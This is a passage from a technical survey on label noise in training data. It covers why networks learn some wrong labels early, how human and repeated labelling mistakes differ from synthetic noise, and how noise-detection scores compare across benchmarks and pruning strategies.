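All the scores described so far depend on wrong labels being harder for a network to learn, or easier for it to forget, than right ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that this holds for a two-layer convolutional network under certain conditions. In the paper's model of the data, each example combines a signal that depends on its class with noise that doesn't. The network first fits all the correctly labelled examples through the signals they share, but not the mislabelled ones. It uses the noise to fit the wrong labels only later, when the loss is already low.

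In this model, nothing in a mislabelled input supports its wrong label, but in real images something often does. A photograph of an aeroplane over the sea, for example, shares its background with many pictures of ships. If someone labels it "ship", a network may learn that label within a few epochs, and the image's scores will then look like those of an easy, correctly labelled one.

### Early-learned mistakes do more damage

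Yuan and colleagues tested whether it matters when a network learns a wrong label. They gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images instance-dependent wrong labels, which left 30,000 correctly labelled images and 20,000 mislabelled ones. They counted an image as learned once the network had predicted its assigned label at two successive epochs. They sorted the mislabelled images by learning time into five groups of 4,000 and trained a new network on each group together with the 30,000 correctly labelled images.

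About 12% of the labels were wrong in every set, but test accuracy was lowest with the earliest-learned group. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. Yuan and colleagues also estimated how much each training image raised the loss on clean held-out images. The estimated harm averaged 4.96 for the 4,000 wrong labels learned first and 3.01 for the 4,000 learned last. The share of wrong labels left after filtering is therefore an incomplete measure of a filter's quality, because the remaining mistakes may be the most harmful ones.

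To find out why a network learns some wrong labels early, the researchers examined its internal representation of the images after ten epochs, this time with 20% noise. They divided each mislabelled image's distance from the centre of its assigned class by its distance from the centre of its true class. A ratio below one means the image is closer to its assigned class than to its true one. The median ratio was 0.83 for images whose wrong labels the network learned early and 3.92 for the other mislabelled images.

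These distances partly reflect what the network had already learned, since a network that predicts "ship" for an image will tend to place it near the ships. In a more convincing test, the researchers first trained a network on only the 30,000 correctly labelled images and then added each group of mistakes in turn. The network still learned the earliest group fastest, so something in those images must suit their wrong labels. One image showed an aeroplane with a large area of sea behind it and was labelled "ship". Another, from CIFAR-100, had a mostly orange background and was labelled "orange".

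The sea is a shortcut, a feature that often goes with a class without defining it. Suppose early in training a network gives the aeroplane picture probabilities of 0.9 for "ship" and 0.1 for "aeroplane". With the wrong label "ship", its EL2N is 0.14 and its margin is about 2.2. With the correct label "aeroplane", its EL2N would be 1.27 and its margin about −2.2. A filter based on either score would keep the picture with the wrong label and might delete it with the correct one. Forgetting during further training probably wouldn't expose the wrong label either, because other pictures of ships at sea would keep reinforcing it.

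### Checking early-learned labels with a later network

Early Cutting, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, uses a later state of the network to check the labels it learned first. It builds on *Late Stopping* (2023), a method that repeatedly selects the examples with the shortest learning times. Early Cutting adds a removal step to each round:

1. Train a network on the current data and select the examples it learns earliest. If 40% of the labels are wrong, each of three rounds keeps about 84% of the data, so about 60% is left at the end.
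2. Take the earliest-learned two thirds of the selected examples as candidates for removal.
3. Use the network from the epoch at which it begins to overfit to compute three numbers for each candidate: its loss, the probability of the predicted class, and the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input pixels.
4. Remove the candidates that are in the top 10% for loss, the top 20% for predicted probability and the bottom 20% for gradient length.

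After the last round, a new network trains from scratch on the remaining data.

By the later epoch, the network may have learned enough about wings from other aeroplanes to recognise the one over the sea. If it now gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.98 and the label, "ship", 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the network is confident in a prediction that contradicts the label. But it may be just as confident in a wrong prediction for a correctly labelled hard example, so the method also uses the gradient. A small gradient means that slight changes to the pixels would hardly affect the loss, so the prediction that contradicts the label is stable.

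The table shows what the removal step added to selection by learning time on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, with accuracy in per cent. Pair noise relabels some examples from each class as one specific other class, while the asymmetric noise in this test relabels them as similar classes.

| Noise | Accuracy without removal | Accuracy with removal | Images removed | Correctly labelled images among them |
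|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 89.4 | 89.7 | 98 | 43 |
| Asymmetric | 84.3 | 84.9 | 191 | 9 |
| Pair | 84.7 | 85.9 | 161 | 87 |
| Instance-dependent | 83.1 | 84.3 | 300 | 26 |

The method removes few correctly labelled images, and Yuan and colleagues argue that losing them matters little because images learned early tend to be redundant. Under pair noise, accuracy rose by 1.2 points even though more than half of the removed images had correct labels. The gain is surprisingly large for so few removed images. Under instance-dependent noise, about 12% of the selected labels were still wrong after the removal. Some of the gain may be variation between training runs, which was around 0.3 points in the paper's other CIFAR-10 experiments.

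The complete method also did better than its competitors on human labels. On CIFAR-100 with 40% human labelling errors, it reached 66.5%, compared with 57.3% for *Late Stopping*. But it also trained two networks that learned from each other's predictions, so the removal step may not account for the whole difference. Yuan and colleagues tested only image classification. They warn that when classes are very unequal in size, the method could confuse correctly labelled examples of rare classes with mislabelled examples learned early, and remove them.

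### A case where networks fit wrong labels first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks can fit even random wrong labels faster than correct ones at the start of training. Their task was modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and predicts the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. They replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones and trained two-layer networks on half of all possible pairs.

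During the first epochs of full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with several optimisers and in both small and large networks. The difference in speed was modest, but larger when fewer labels were wrong.

Liu and Lu explain the result by comparing how much an update helps the two groups of examples. Let $g_c$ and $g_n$ be the summed loss gradients of the $n_c$ correctly labelled and $n_n$ mislabelled examples. A small full-batch update lowers the average loss of each group roughly in proportion to

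$$s_c = \frac{g_c \cdot (g_c + g_n)}{n_c} \qquad\qquad s_n = \frac{g_n \cdot (g_c + g_n)}{n_n}$$

At the start of training, the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both $s_c$ and $s_n$ were positive, so each update still helped both groups. Liu and Lu argue that the mislabelled examples get a larger push per example because there are fewer of them. Full-batch training repeats this push in every update. With small batches, the mislabelled examples differ from one update to the next, so their pushes don't add up in the same way and the effect weakens or may disappear.

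Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the conflict between the gradients also does more harm per example in the smaller group. The task probably matters too. In modular addition, networks find the general rule long after they have fitted the training set, so at first they have to memorise the correct labels one by one, just as they do the wrong ones. The correct labels then lack the quickly learned patterns that usually let a network fit them sooner.

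Liu and Lu also tested handwritten digits from MNIST. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network predicted 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one epoch. After two epochs, the figures were 6.5% and 46.3%. A network that had memorised nothing would predict nearly as many of the wrong labels, although Liu and Lu take the first epoch as evidence that the effect extends beyond arithmetic. If a network misclassifies 97.1% of the images, a random wrong label will match about one in nine of its mistaken predictions, which gives a match for 10.8% of the mislabelled images. The same calculation for the second epoch gives 6.0%.

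The evidence for faster fitting of random noise therefore comes mainly from arithmetic tasks with full-batch training. Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from image classifiers trained on small batches, where this effect is probably a minor problem.

### From random noise to human mistakes

Human labelling errors are a more common problem. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. Several tests described earlier use the resulting labels, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Three people labelled each image in CIFAR-10N, and about 18% of their individual labels were wrong. Taking a majority vote halved that share. In CIFAR-100N, where only one person labelled each image, 40.2% of the labels were wrong.

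Wei and colleagues compared the human labels with synthetic labels that matched their rate of confusion for each pair of classes. They divided the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters by appearance and measured how often each wrong label occurred in each cluster. These rates were similar across clusters under synthetic noise, but under human noise they differed far more than chance would explain. For example, people mislabel some kinds of deer more often than others, and a network can learn to copy that pattern.

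Networks also became confident in wrong human labels more readily than in wrong synthetic ones. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, ordinary training was 9 points less accurate with human labels than with matched synthetic ones. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only 1.2 points. Some methods designed for noisy labels showed almost no difference, and one did slightly better with the human labels. Human noise is usually harder, but the gap depends on the dataset and the method.

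Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, looked more directly at whether such mistakes can be detected. They used 1,500 networks and CIFAR-10N labels, about 17% of which were wrong. Like Feldman and Zhang, they compared networks trained with and without an example, but they examined the probability of predicting the assigned label separately in each case, rather than only the difference between the two.

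If both probabilities are high, the network has learned the label from other examples, as it does for an ordinary correct label. Wrong human labels had probabilities above 0.6 on both measures noticeably more often than synthetic wrong labels did. Networks failed to learn many of the synthetic wrong labels even when they trained on them.

The wrong human labels with two high probabilities tended to form tight clusters. Some were deer labelled "horse", although a few of these animals look like moose and fit neither label well. Lim and colleagues imitated this pattern by choosing random clusters of similar images and relabelling each whole cluster as the nearest other class. With 35% of the labels wrong, ordinary training on CIFAR-100 reached 46.2% accuracy with this clustered noise and 63.4% with another kind of instance-dependent noise, which changes labels mainly near a network's class boundaries.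 The clustered test is extreme, since only some human mistakes form clusters.

Most human labelling mistakes still get suspicious scores, as EL2N's high AUROC in the tests by Horváth and colleagues showed. But the mistakes a detector misses are likely to include those that a network learns as if they were correct, and these tend to do the most harm.

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that label noise from web searches usually did less harm than random label changes. They collected images from web searches, paid people to check the labels, and put controlled shares of mislabelled images into two datasets. When they trained networks from scratch to distinguish 196 car models, the best accuracy, averaged over ten noise levels from 0% to 80%, was 77.7% with web noise and 53.8% with random changes.

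With random label changes, accuracy on clean images peaked early and then fell, as Arpit and colleagues had found. With web noise it fell much less, and on the car images it hardly fell. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn general patterns first under web noise, in which case stopping early would help little. But a small fall could also mean that memorising these images does little harm. Many of them show things that belong to none of the dataset's classes, so memorising them may not interfere much with classifying images that do belong.

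### Mistakes that repeat

Even a small number of wrong labels can be easy to learn if they all follow the same pattern. Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, labelled every parked aeroplane in CIFAR-10 as an "automobile" and left the flying ones correctly labelled. Only 2.7% of the dataset's labels were wrong, but the network learned those labels at the start of training, so stopping early didn't prevent this. In Clothing1M, a web-labelled clothing dataset, they also found naturally occurring cases, such as a cluster of sleep T-shirts labelled "underwear".

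They then built a harder test from CIFAR-100's 20 groups of five related classes, using the groups as labels. In each group, they relabelled examples of one class as the next group, so that some whales, for example, became "fish". To make 20% of all labels wrong, they had to relabel every example of the chosen classes, including every whale. Test accuracy fell from 85.2% with correct labels to 68.5%. That is almost exactly four fifths of 85.2%, as one would expect if the network learned the other four classes in each group as well as before, and learned to call whales fish about as well as it would have learned their correct label.

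Bai and colleagues also kept the network's internal representation and retrained only its last layer with correct labels. Accuracy rose to 81.7%, compared with 73.4% when the representation came from training with 20% uniform noise. The representation still separated whales from fish, but the last layer had to be trained on correct labels to use that difference.

Their remedy, NoiseCluster, is meant to work without correct labels. It trains the network well past the usual early stopping point and groups the images within each labelled class by their internal representation. It assumes that the largest group is correctly labelled and gives every other group the label of the nearest class. This raised accuracy from 70.4% to 80.2% when 60% of the whales were mislabelled, and from 65.2% to 72.7% when all of them were. The assumption is risky for hard examples, since a rare breed of dog that forms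 its own group keeps its label only if the nearest class is dogs.

Copies of a single mislabelled picture cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a dataset contains ten near-identical pictures of one bird, all labelled "dog". All ten raise the picture's "dog" logit in every epoch, so the network learns the label sooner and the picture's AUM is higher. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score would be close to zero for each copy, because the network still learns the label from the other nine. SSFT has the same problem. If the dataset is split in half at random, there is a 0.2% chance that all ten copies end up in the same half, so the second half will nearly always contain copies that reinforce the wrong label.

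### Starting from a pretrained network

A network pretrained on other data should depend less on the noisy labels. Jiang and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised the average accuracy on randomly mislabelled car images from 53.8% to 70.0%. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 82.3%, but the network had already seen correct labels for those classes.

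But pretraining can also make a network learn wrong labels faster. Bai and colleagues pretrained two networks on the images without labels, then trained them with 18% of the labels wrong in the whales-as-fish pattern. Both networks learned the correct and the wrong labels quickly, and the better network learned the wrong ones faster than the other did. After a few epochs, the gap between correct and wrong labels was much smaller than in a network trained from scratch.

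Pretraining can therefore raise accuracy while making training dynamics less informative. If the useful difference lasts only a few epochs, a score that records one value per epoch captures it in only a few values. Recording the network's outputs several times per epoch might help, though none of these studies tested this.

A pretrained network can also provide evidence that the training record lacks. Lim and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, to find the 100 images most similar to each training image, then mixed the image's assigned label with those of its neighbours. If the deer in a tight cluster are all labelled "dog", an image's ten nearest neighbours may share the mistake, but its 100 nearest are likely to include some correctly labelled deer. On CIFAR-100 with 35% clustered noise, adding this step to an existing method raised its accuracy from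 50.3% to 58.8%.

### Why a consistent mistake looks like a true pattern

When every whale in a dataset is labelled "fish", no score computed from training can show that the labels are wrong. The annotators may have mislabelled every whale, or the class "fish" may be meant to include whales, in which case they made no mistakes. The training set is the same in both cases, so a network trained with the same random seed would go through the same updates and produce the same margins, losses and forgetting times. Collecting more data from the same annotators would not help.

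In general, the probability of seeing an assigned label $\tilde y$ on an input $x$ is

$$P(\tilde y \mid x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, P(\tilde y \mid y, x)$$

where $y$ is the true label. The first factor on the right describes the world and the second describes the annotators' mistakes. The data provide information only about the left side, and many combinations of the two factors give the same result. *Label Noise Ignorance is Bliss* notes that methods which correct for known rates of confusion need extra assumptions to estimate those rates from the data.

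Many methods get around this by assuming, as the small-loss rule does, that the right label is more frequent than any particular wrong one. That assumption fails for some classes in CIFAR-100N, where Wei and colleagues found that the most common human label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. A method that relies on the majority label would treat the correctly labelled shrews as mislabelled.

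The missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as a written definition of the classes, a set of carefully checked examples or a model trained on other data. Asking more people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. In CIFAR-10N, all three annotators agreed on 60.27% of the images. They chose the original CIFAR-10 label for 59.79% and a different label for the remaining 0.48%, or about 240 images. In some of these, all three annotators were probably wrong, and in others the original label may be wrong. The votes alone can't show which label is right, so someone who knows the classes well has to look at the images.

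## How well do the scores perform when compared on the same data?

The studies in the earlier sections used different datasets, networks and measures, so comparing their figures can't show which score best separates mislabelled examples from hard ones. A fair test needs a dataset that identifies which examples are mislabelled and which are correctly labelled but hard. It also needs to report a separate error rate for each group, which few comparisons do.

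### What an overall figure can hide

Suppose 50,000 training examples include 1,000 mislabelled and 5,000 hard ones. A detector flags 900 of the mislabelled examples, 1,500 of the hard ones and 440 of the other 44,000. It finds 90% of the mislabelled examples, but only 900 of its 2,840 flags are correct, a precision of 32%. Deleting everything it flags would also remove 30% of the hard examples.

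The usual summary figures look much better. The false-alarm rate over all correctly labelled examples is 4%. If the detector only sorts examples into flagged and unflagged and we break ties at random, its AUROC is 0.93. The AUROC is 0.80 when we compare the mislabelled examples with only the hard ones. The overall AUROC is higher because nine out of ten correctly labelled examples are easy, and nearly any score ranks those correctly.

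At a higher noise level, the loss of hard examples would be even less visible in the detector's precision. If 10,000 of the 50,000 labels were wrong and the detector flagged the same share of each group, its precision would be 83%, but it would still discard 30% of the hard examples.

### Varying hardness and noise separately

In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) built datasets with controlled levels of hardness and label noise. They gave each of the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet one of five levels of each, with eight classes for each combination. The noise level set the chance, from 0% to 40%, that a label was replaced at random, and about 20% of all labels ended up wrong.

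They made classes hard in three ways, each in its own dataset:

- **Rarity:** each step up in hardness halves the number of images in a class, so the hardest classes have a sixteenth as many as the easiest.
- **Diversity:** all classes are the same size, but the easiest consist mostly of rotated, flipped or otherwise altered copies of a few originals.
- **Closeness to a class boundary:** small pixel changes push an image towards another class, and the researchers keep it only if an accurate pretrained network still classifies it correctly.

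Most measures, including loss, confidence and AUM, got worse as either hardness or noise increased, so they could not separate the two. The exception was the static centroid distance, proposed by Forouzesh and Thiran, which grew with noise but not with hardness. It is the distance between the network's internal representation of an image and the average representation of all images with the same label, taken when training accuracy first reaches 50%. Their explanation is that the representations of hard images in a class move closer together during training, while a mislabelled image looks unlike the rest of its assigned class and often stays apart.

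Their full method combines this distance with the share of epochs in which the network predicted the assigned label. It fits three bell-shaped clusters, meant to capture easy, hard and mislabelled examples, to these two values and discards the cluster where the distance is large and the share is low. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels each method removed, followed by the percentage of hard examples it kept.

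| Method | Rarity | Diversity | Closeness to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUM, cut at the median | 86 / 0.1 | 90 / 37 | 99 / 51 |
| Final loss, two clusters | 10 / 57 | 34 / 66 | 22 / 79 |
| Loss summed over epochs, two clusters | 52 / 12 | 63 / 69 | 97 / 70 |
| Accuracy and centroid distance | 46 / 61 | 43 / 68 | 68 / 77 |

The combined method is the most even of the four, but it does neither task very well when hard classes are rare, missing more than half of the wrong labels and discarding 39% of the hard examples. On the diversity dataset, the summed loss removes 63% of the wrong labels, compared with 43% for the combined method, and keeps about the same share of the hard examples.

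The comparison puts AUM at a disadvantage because Forouzesh and Thiran cut its ranking at the median, which discarded half of the data when only a fifth was mislabelled. Pleiss and colleagues would have set the cut-off with threshold samples. But the cut-off can't explain the whole result, since discarding half of the data at random would have kept 50% of the rare-class images, and AUM kept almost none.

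The researchers then trained new networks on the examples each method had kept and tested them on data with equal numbers from every class. On the rarity dataset, test accuracy was 34.9% with the combined method and 23.9% with AUM. Clustering by final loss gave 31.1%, although it had removed only a tenth of the wrong labels. Losing the small classes evidently lowered accuracy more than keeping the wrong labels did. On the other two datasets, the summed loss gave slightly higher accuracy than the combined method, with 45.6% against 45.4% and 50.7% against 49.8%.

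On CIFAR-10 with human labels, 9% of which were wrong, the combined method reached 89.9%, half a point above the best alternative. On Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with about 8% of labels wrong, four methods were within 0.3 points of one another.

The centroid distance may also fail to protect the hard examples people most want to keep. In these datasets, whole classes are hard, so the average of a hard class comes from other hard images. But if a hairless dog is in a class of mostly ordinary dogs, its representation may be far from the class average, like that of a mislabelled bird. Feldman's argument for memorising rare examples is about such subpopulations within a class, which the experiments did not include.

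### Scores that respond to every kind of difficulty

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* covers more methods but tests them on an easier task. It compares 13 scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, in more than 14,000 combinations of score, dataset, network and type of difficulty. The researchers altered some examples and measured how well each score found them. They changed labels, added pixel noise, inserted images from an unrelated dataset, or made images atypical by shifting them partly out of the frame or magnifying them.

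Scores based on the assigned label's probability or margin over training, such as those from data maps and AUM, were the best all-round detectors. This is useful for finding anything unusual in a dataset, but it is partly a drawback for someone who wants to delete only the wrong labels, because the same score also picks out oddly framed images. Nearly all of the tests used one type of difficulty at a time, so they can't show how often a score would confuse two types in the same dataset. One additional test combined two types, but it put wrong labels on images that were also degraded, and both counted as examples to find.

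The results suggest that random wrong labels are much easier to detect than atypical images. Wrong labels that follow plausible confusions were also harder to detect than random ones. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* calls these labels instance-specific, but its sample code assigns them from a fixed list, for example relabelling automobiles as trucks. This is asymmetric noise by the definitions used here. A measure of distance from the class average detected it very well, which fits the results of Forouzesh and Thiran.

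Most differences between scores of the same family were not statistically significant, so choosing AUM or average confidence over a gradient-based score mattered more than choosing between the two. GraNd, the gradient length that EL2N approximates, did well when few examples were altered but did worse than simpler scores when many were.

### Seventeen tests of noise detection

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) is the most detailed recent comparison of noise detectors. Of its 17 test cases, six use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, four use images with real labelling errors, and seven use tabular data with 20% uniform noise.

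Every detector flags exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels, and the benchmark reports the share of wrong labels the detector misses. Each missed wrong label therefore means one false alarm, so the miss rate is also the share of flags that are false. It should be compared with the miss rate of random flagging, which would be 80% at 20% noise but only 50% at 50% noise.

Pickler and colleagues break each detector down into a measure of disagreement between the network's output and the label, and a way of combining that measure over epochs. This let them test combinations that nobody had tried. The most reliable was one of these. It averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then computes a margin from the averages:

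$$\max_{k \neq y} \ln \bar p_k - \ln \bar p_y$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ and $y$ is the assigned label. A high value suggests the label is wrong, the reverse of AUM. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed.

| Score | CIFAR-100, uniform, 20% | CIFAR-100, pair, 20% | CIFAR-10, human, 9% | CIFAR-10, human, 40% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
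| Loss at the last epoch | 12.6 | 49.3 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Learning time | 13.3 | 25.8 | 47.1 | 30.0 | 44.9 | 42.8 |
| Share of epochs misclassified | 12.5 | 17.7 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Average confidence | 9.8 | 41.4 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| AUM | 9.0 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Margin of average probabilities | 9.5 | 17.7 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |

The largest differences are under pair noise, where all the mistakes in a class go to one other class. Suppose a network gives a bird mislabelled as a dog probabilities of 0.4 for "dog" and 0.6 for "bird". It gives a correctly labelled rare dog 0.3 for "dog" and no more than 0.1 for any other class. The rare dog has the higher loss (1.20 against 0.92), so it ranks as more suspicious by loss. The margin ranks the two correctly, because the network gives "dog" the highest probability for the rare dog but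 not for the bird. This may also be why margins did well on most of the human labels, since people tend to confuse an image's class with one or two particular others.

The way of averaging also matters, because averaging the probabilities before computing the margin gives a single confident epoch less influence. Suppose an image's assigned label has a probability of 0.5 at one epoch and 0.001 at another, and one other class has the rest. Its AUM, which averages the margins, is about −3.5, mainly because of the second epoch. If another image's assigned label has a probability of 0.1 at both epochs, its AUM is −2.2, so the first image looks more suspicious. With averaged probabilities, the first image's margin is only −1.1 and the second's stays at −2.2, so the second looks more suspicious.

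Any kind of averaging usually worked better than relying on one epoch. Learning time did poorly on most of the images because it depends on the first epoch at which the network predicts the label, and that prediction may be a temporary fluctuation. On a table of sensor readings of human movement, the network had memorised many wrong labels by the end of training. The loss at the last epoch missed 33.9% of them, while the average loss missed 5.5%.

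Tuning made little difference overall and rarely changed the ranking. Pickler and colleagues checked a small share of the labels and used them to choose which epochs to average over. With 5% of the labels checked, the margin of average probabilities improved from 12.6% to 11.4% on the noisier human labels. Methods with more settings gained more. But tuning on very few labels could make results much worse. On a mushroom dataset with 5,898 training rows, choosing the epochs using 1% of the labels, about 59 rows, raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 12.4%.

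Even the best detectors made many mistakes on real labels. On CIFAR-10 with 9% human errors, a detector with a miss rate of 23.4% leaves about 1,050 wrong labels in place and flags about 1,050 correct ones. The benchmark doesn't report how many of those false alarms were hard examples. It assumes an expert will correct every flagged label, so a false alarm wastes time but loses no data. Deleting the flagged images instead would also remove all the correctly labelled ones among them.

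One class in the checked part of Clothing1M had 1,185 wrong labels and 149 correct ones. Most detectors did no better than chance on that class, as one would expect when wrong labels outnumber correct ones.

### When labels come from imperfect rules

The cut-off in that benchmark comes from the true noise rate, which people seldom know. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, tested what happens when people have to choose the cut-off. They trained about three million models on 19 text and tabular datasets. Most of their experiments used labels from automatic rules, which might, for example, mark every message that mentions a prize as spam. Between 3% and 50% of these labels were wrong, and the mistakes depended on the input. They also tested the same datasets with uniform noise.

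For each detector, George and colleagues tried removing between 0% and 90% of the training examples and chose the share that gave the lowest loss on a validation set. When the validation labels were correct, filtering usually produced a better classifier than training on everything. When the validation labels came from the same faulty rules as the training labels, filtering brought no improvement, and the chosen share was usually zero. A classifier that repeats the rules' mistakes does well on a validation set with the same mistakes, so removing mislabelled examples from the training data seems to make the classifier worse. George and colleagues point out that anyone with enough correct labels to choose a cut-off might do better to train on them.

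Three more of their results bear on how to read other comparisons:

- **Noise type:** a detector's results under uniform noise did not predict its results on the rule-based labels.
- **Ranking quality:** AUROC was only mildly related to the quality of the classifier trained after filtering.
- **Class balance:** most detectors removed proportionally more examples from minority classes.

The last result may partly explain the mild relation with AUROC, since two detectors with the same error rate can discard examples of very different value. But filtering each class separately, which keeps the class proportions fixed, made little difference on average, so protecting small classes isn't enough. This is perhaps because a detector can still discard the rare examples within each class.

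No detector was best overall. AGRA, which checks whether an example's gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient of other examples, was the most consistent when the researchers corrected the 10% of labels that each detector ranked as least trustworthy, but its results overlapped heavily with those of the other detectors. Forgetting counts did badly, but this is weak evidence about how they perform in deep networks, because the classifiers were linear models and boosted decision trees, and the researchers did not tune each score at length.

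### How far a ranking depends on the run and the model

A detector can have the same miss rate in two runs but flag different examples. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* found the most reproducible rankings with distance from the class average and with scores that average probabilities, margins or losses over training. Agreement fell only slightly when an 18-layer network replaced a small seven-layer one. Pleiss and colleagues had also found close agreement for AUM across six networks.

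Even when overall agreement is high, individual examples can change rank a lot, and Kwok and colleagues found that hard examples generally had the least stable scores. The examples whose treatment matters most are therefore the most likely to cross the cut-off when the random seed changes.

Agreement may also be much lower when training starts from a pretrained network, as Daga and Ramu found for the forgetting rates they estimated. The benchmarks do not include their score, so the lower agreement may come from the score as well as the pretraining.

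The kind of model affects detection more than the size of a network does. George and colleagues found that linear models usually made better detectors than boosted trees on their data, even when the final classifier was a boosted tree. Detection was also better on datasets where the underlying model classified well. A model that can't learn the correct pattern has little basis for recognising labels that break it.

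Boosted trees seem to learn correct labels before wrong ones, as most image networks do. When Eisenbürger and colleagues trained them on mislabelled rows, the trees at first predicted the true class for most of these rows. With 10% pair noise, they predicted the wrong label as often as the true one after about 60 rounds, and with uniform noise after about 95. A score that averages over a fixed number of rounds will therefore reflect more memorisation under pair noise.

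### Detectors that use no training record

Confident learning is the best-known alternative to scores from training dynamics, and Northcutt and colleagues used it for their survey of test sets. It splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels of each part with a network trained on the others, so no network can have memorised the labels it is used to check. For each class, it averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. If this average is 0.8 for "bird", a picture labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.9 for "bird" counts as a likely bird. From these counts, the method estimates how many labels are wrong for each pair of classes and flags that many suspicious examples.

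Pickler and colleagues found that confident learning did worse than the margin at the last epoch in nearly all of their tests, even though its class averages allow for classes the network is generally unsure about, which should help with hard classes. On CIFAR-100 with pair noise, a version of confident learning that flags the estimated number of errors in each class missed 63.1% of the wrong labels, while the margin of average probabilities missed 17.7%.

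Confident learning normally determines how many examples to flag, so fixing that number in advance could put it at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using the number it chose. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web, confident learning missed 33.6% of the wrong labels, while the averaged margin missed 23.9%.

Scoring each example with networks that had not trained on it did not consistently help. When Pickler and colleagues computed AUM this way on CIFAR-100 with pair noise, its miss rate rose from 22.2% to 35.5%. They suggest that each network is weaker because it has less training data, and that scores from different networks may not be comparable. Where a network had memorised many wrong labels, using separate networks did improve a score taken from the last epoch, but averaging the score over the epochs of ordinary training improved it more.

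Nearest-neighbour detectors are older, and George and colleagues trace them to 1972. These detectors find the training examples most similar to a given one and flag its label if the neighbours' labels disagree with it. Newer versions measure similarity with the internal representation of a large pretrained network, so they need no training on the noisy labels. Pickler and colleagues left out these versions because they use outside data, and none of the comparisons above measures how many hard examples they would discard.

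Detectors that use a pretrained model's features would probably make different errors from AUM. A training set with a few thousand dogs may include one hairless breed, but the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures used for pretraining probably include many, so the pretrained model may represent a hairless dog as a dog. If the dataset being checked contains no similar dog, though, most of the image's nearest neighbours could still be cats, and the detector would flag a correct label.

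## How can a training set be pruned when some of its labels are wrong?

A detector only ranks or flags examples. Anyone who wants a smaller or cleaner training set must still decide what to do with the flagged ones, and that decision should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Several pruning methods build this decision into how they select training data.

### What to do with a suspect example

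*Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that, besides deleting, reweighting or correcting an example, one can drop the label and keep the input. The network can still train on an unlabelled picture, for instance by learning to give similar predictions for altered versions of it.

| Action | If the label is wrong | If the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | The mistake is gone | A correct example is lost |
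| Reduce the weight | The mistake does less harm | The network learns the example more slowly |
| Drop the label, keep the input | The mistake is gone and the input is still useful | A correct label is lost |
| Relabel automatically | Good if the new label is right | A new mistake |
| Send to a person | Usually corrected | Wasted time |
| Keep | The network may memorise the mistake | Nothing is lost |

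Discarding a correct example does little harm if many similar ones remain. George and colleagues distinguish regions of the data by how many examples they contain and how well the labels agree. In a dense region where nearly every label is "bird", a "dog" label is almost certainly wrong, and the example can be discarded with little loss. If a dense region is evenly split between two classes, neither label should count as wrong. In a sparse region, one can't tell from the data whether a lone example is a mistake or a useful exception. It therefore makes sense to focus human checking on sparse regions, and to keep those examples if nobody can check them.

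Discarding flagged examples works well when the detector is precise. Most of the examples flagged by Li and colleagues' gradient-based method were mislabelled. Retraining without them raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of examples at random did not help.

Relabelling flagged examples is riskier than discarding them, because the new label that the same method proposes may also be wrong. It was correct for between 39% and 93% of mislabelled examples, with a median of 73%. Suppose the method flags 100 examples, 94 of them mislabelled. At the median rate, relabelling corrects about 69, leaves 25 wrong and replaces the 6 correct labels with wrong ones, so 31 of the 100 labels are wrong afterwards. Discarding the examples removes all the wrong labels but loses all 100 inputs. The proposed labels may be correct more often for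 flagged examples than for missed ones, in which case relabelling would leave fewer errors than this.

Mistakes in the new labels also affect any later pruning. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) pruned half of CIFAR-100 using labels with controlled error rates. At higher error rates, the selected half generally overlapped less with the half chosen using the true labels, and test accuracy was lower.

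Eisenbürger and colleagues compared removal with relabelling on Covertype, a table of forest data, with 30% pair noise. Both reduced the test error considerably, although about 40% of the rows flagged in the first round had correct labels. When they removed the flagged rows, the detector flagged few others in later rounds, and most of those were correctly labelled. Running a detector again can therefore do harm once it has found the obvious mistakes.

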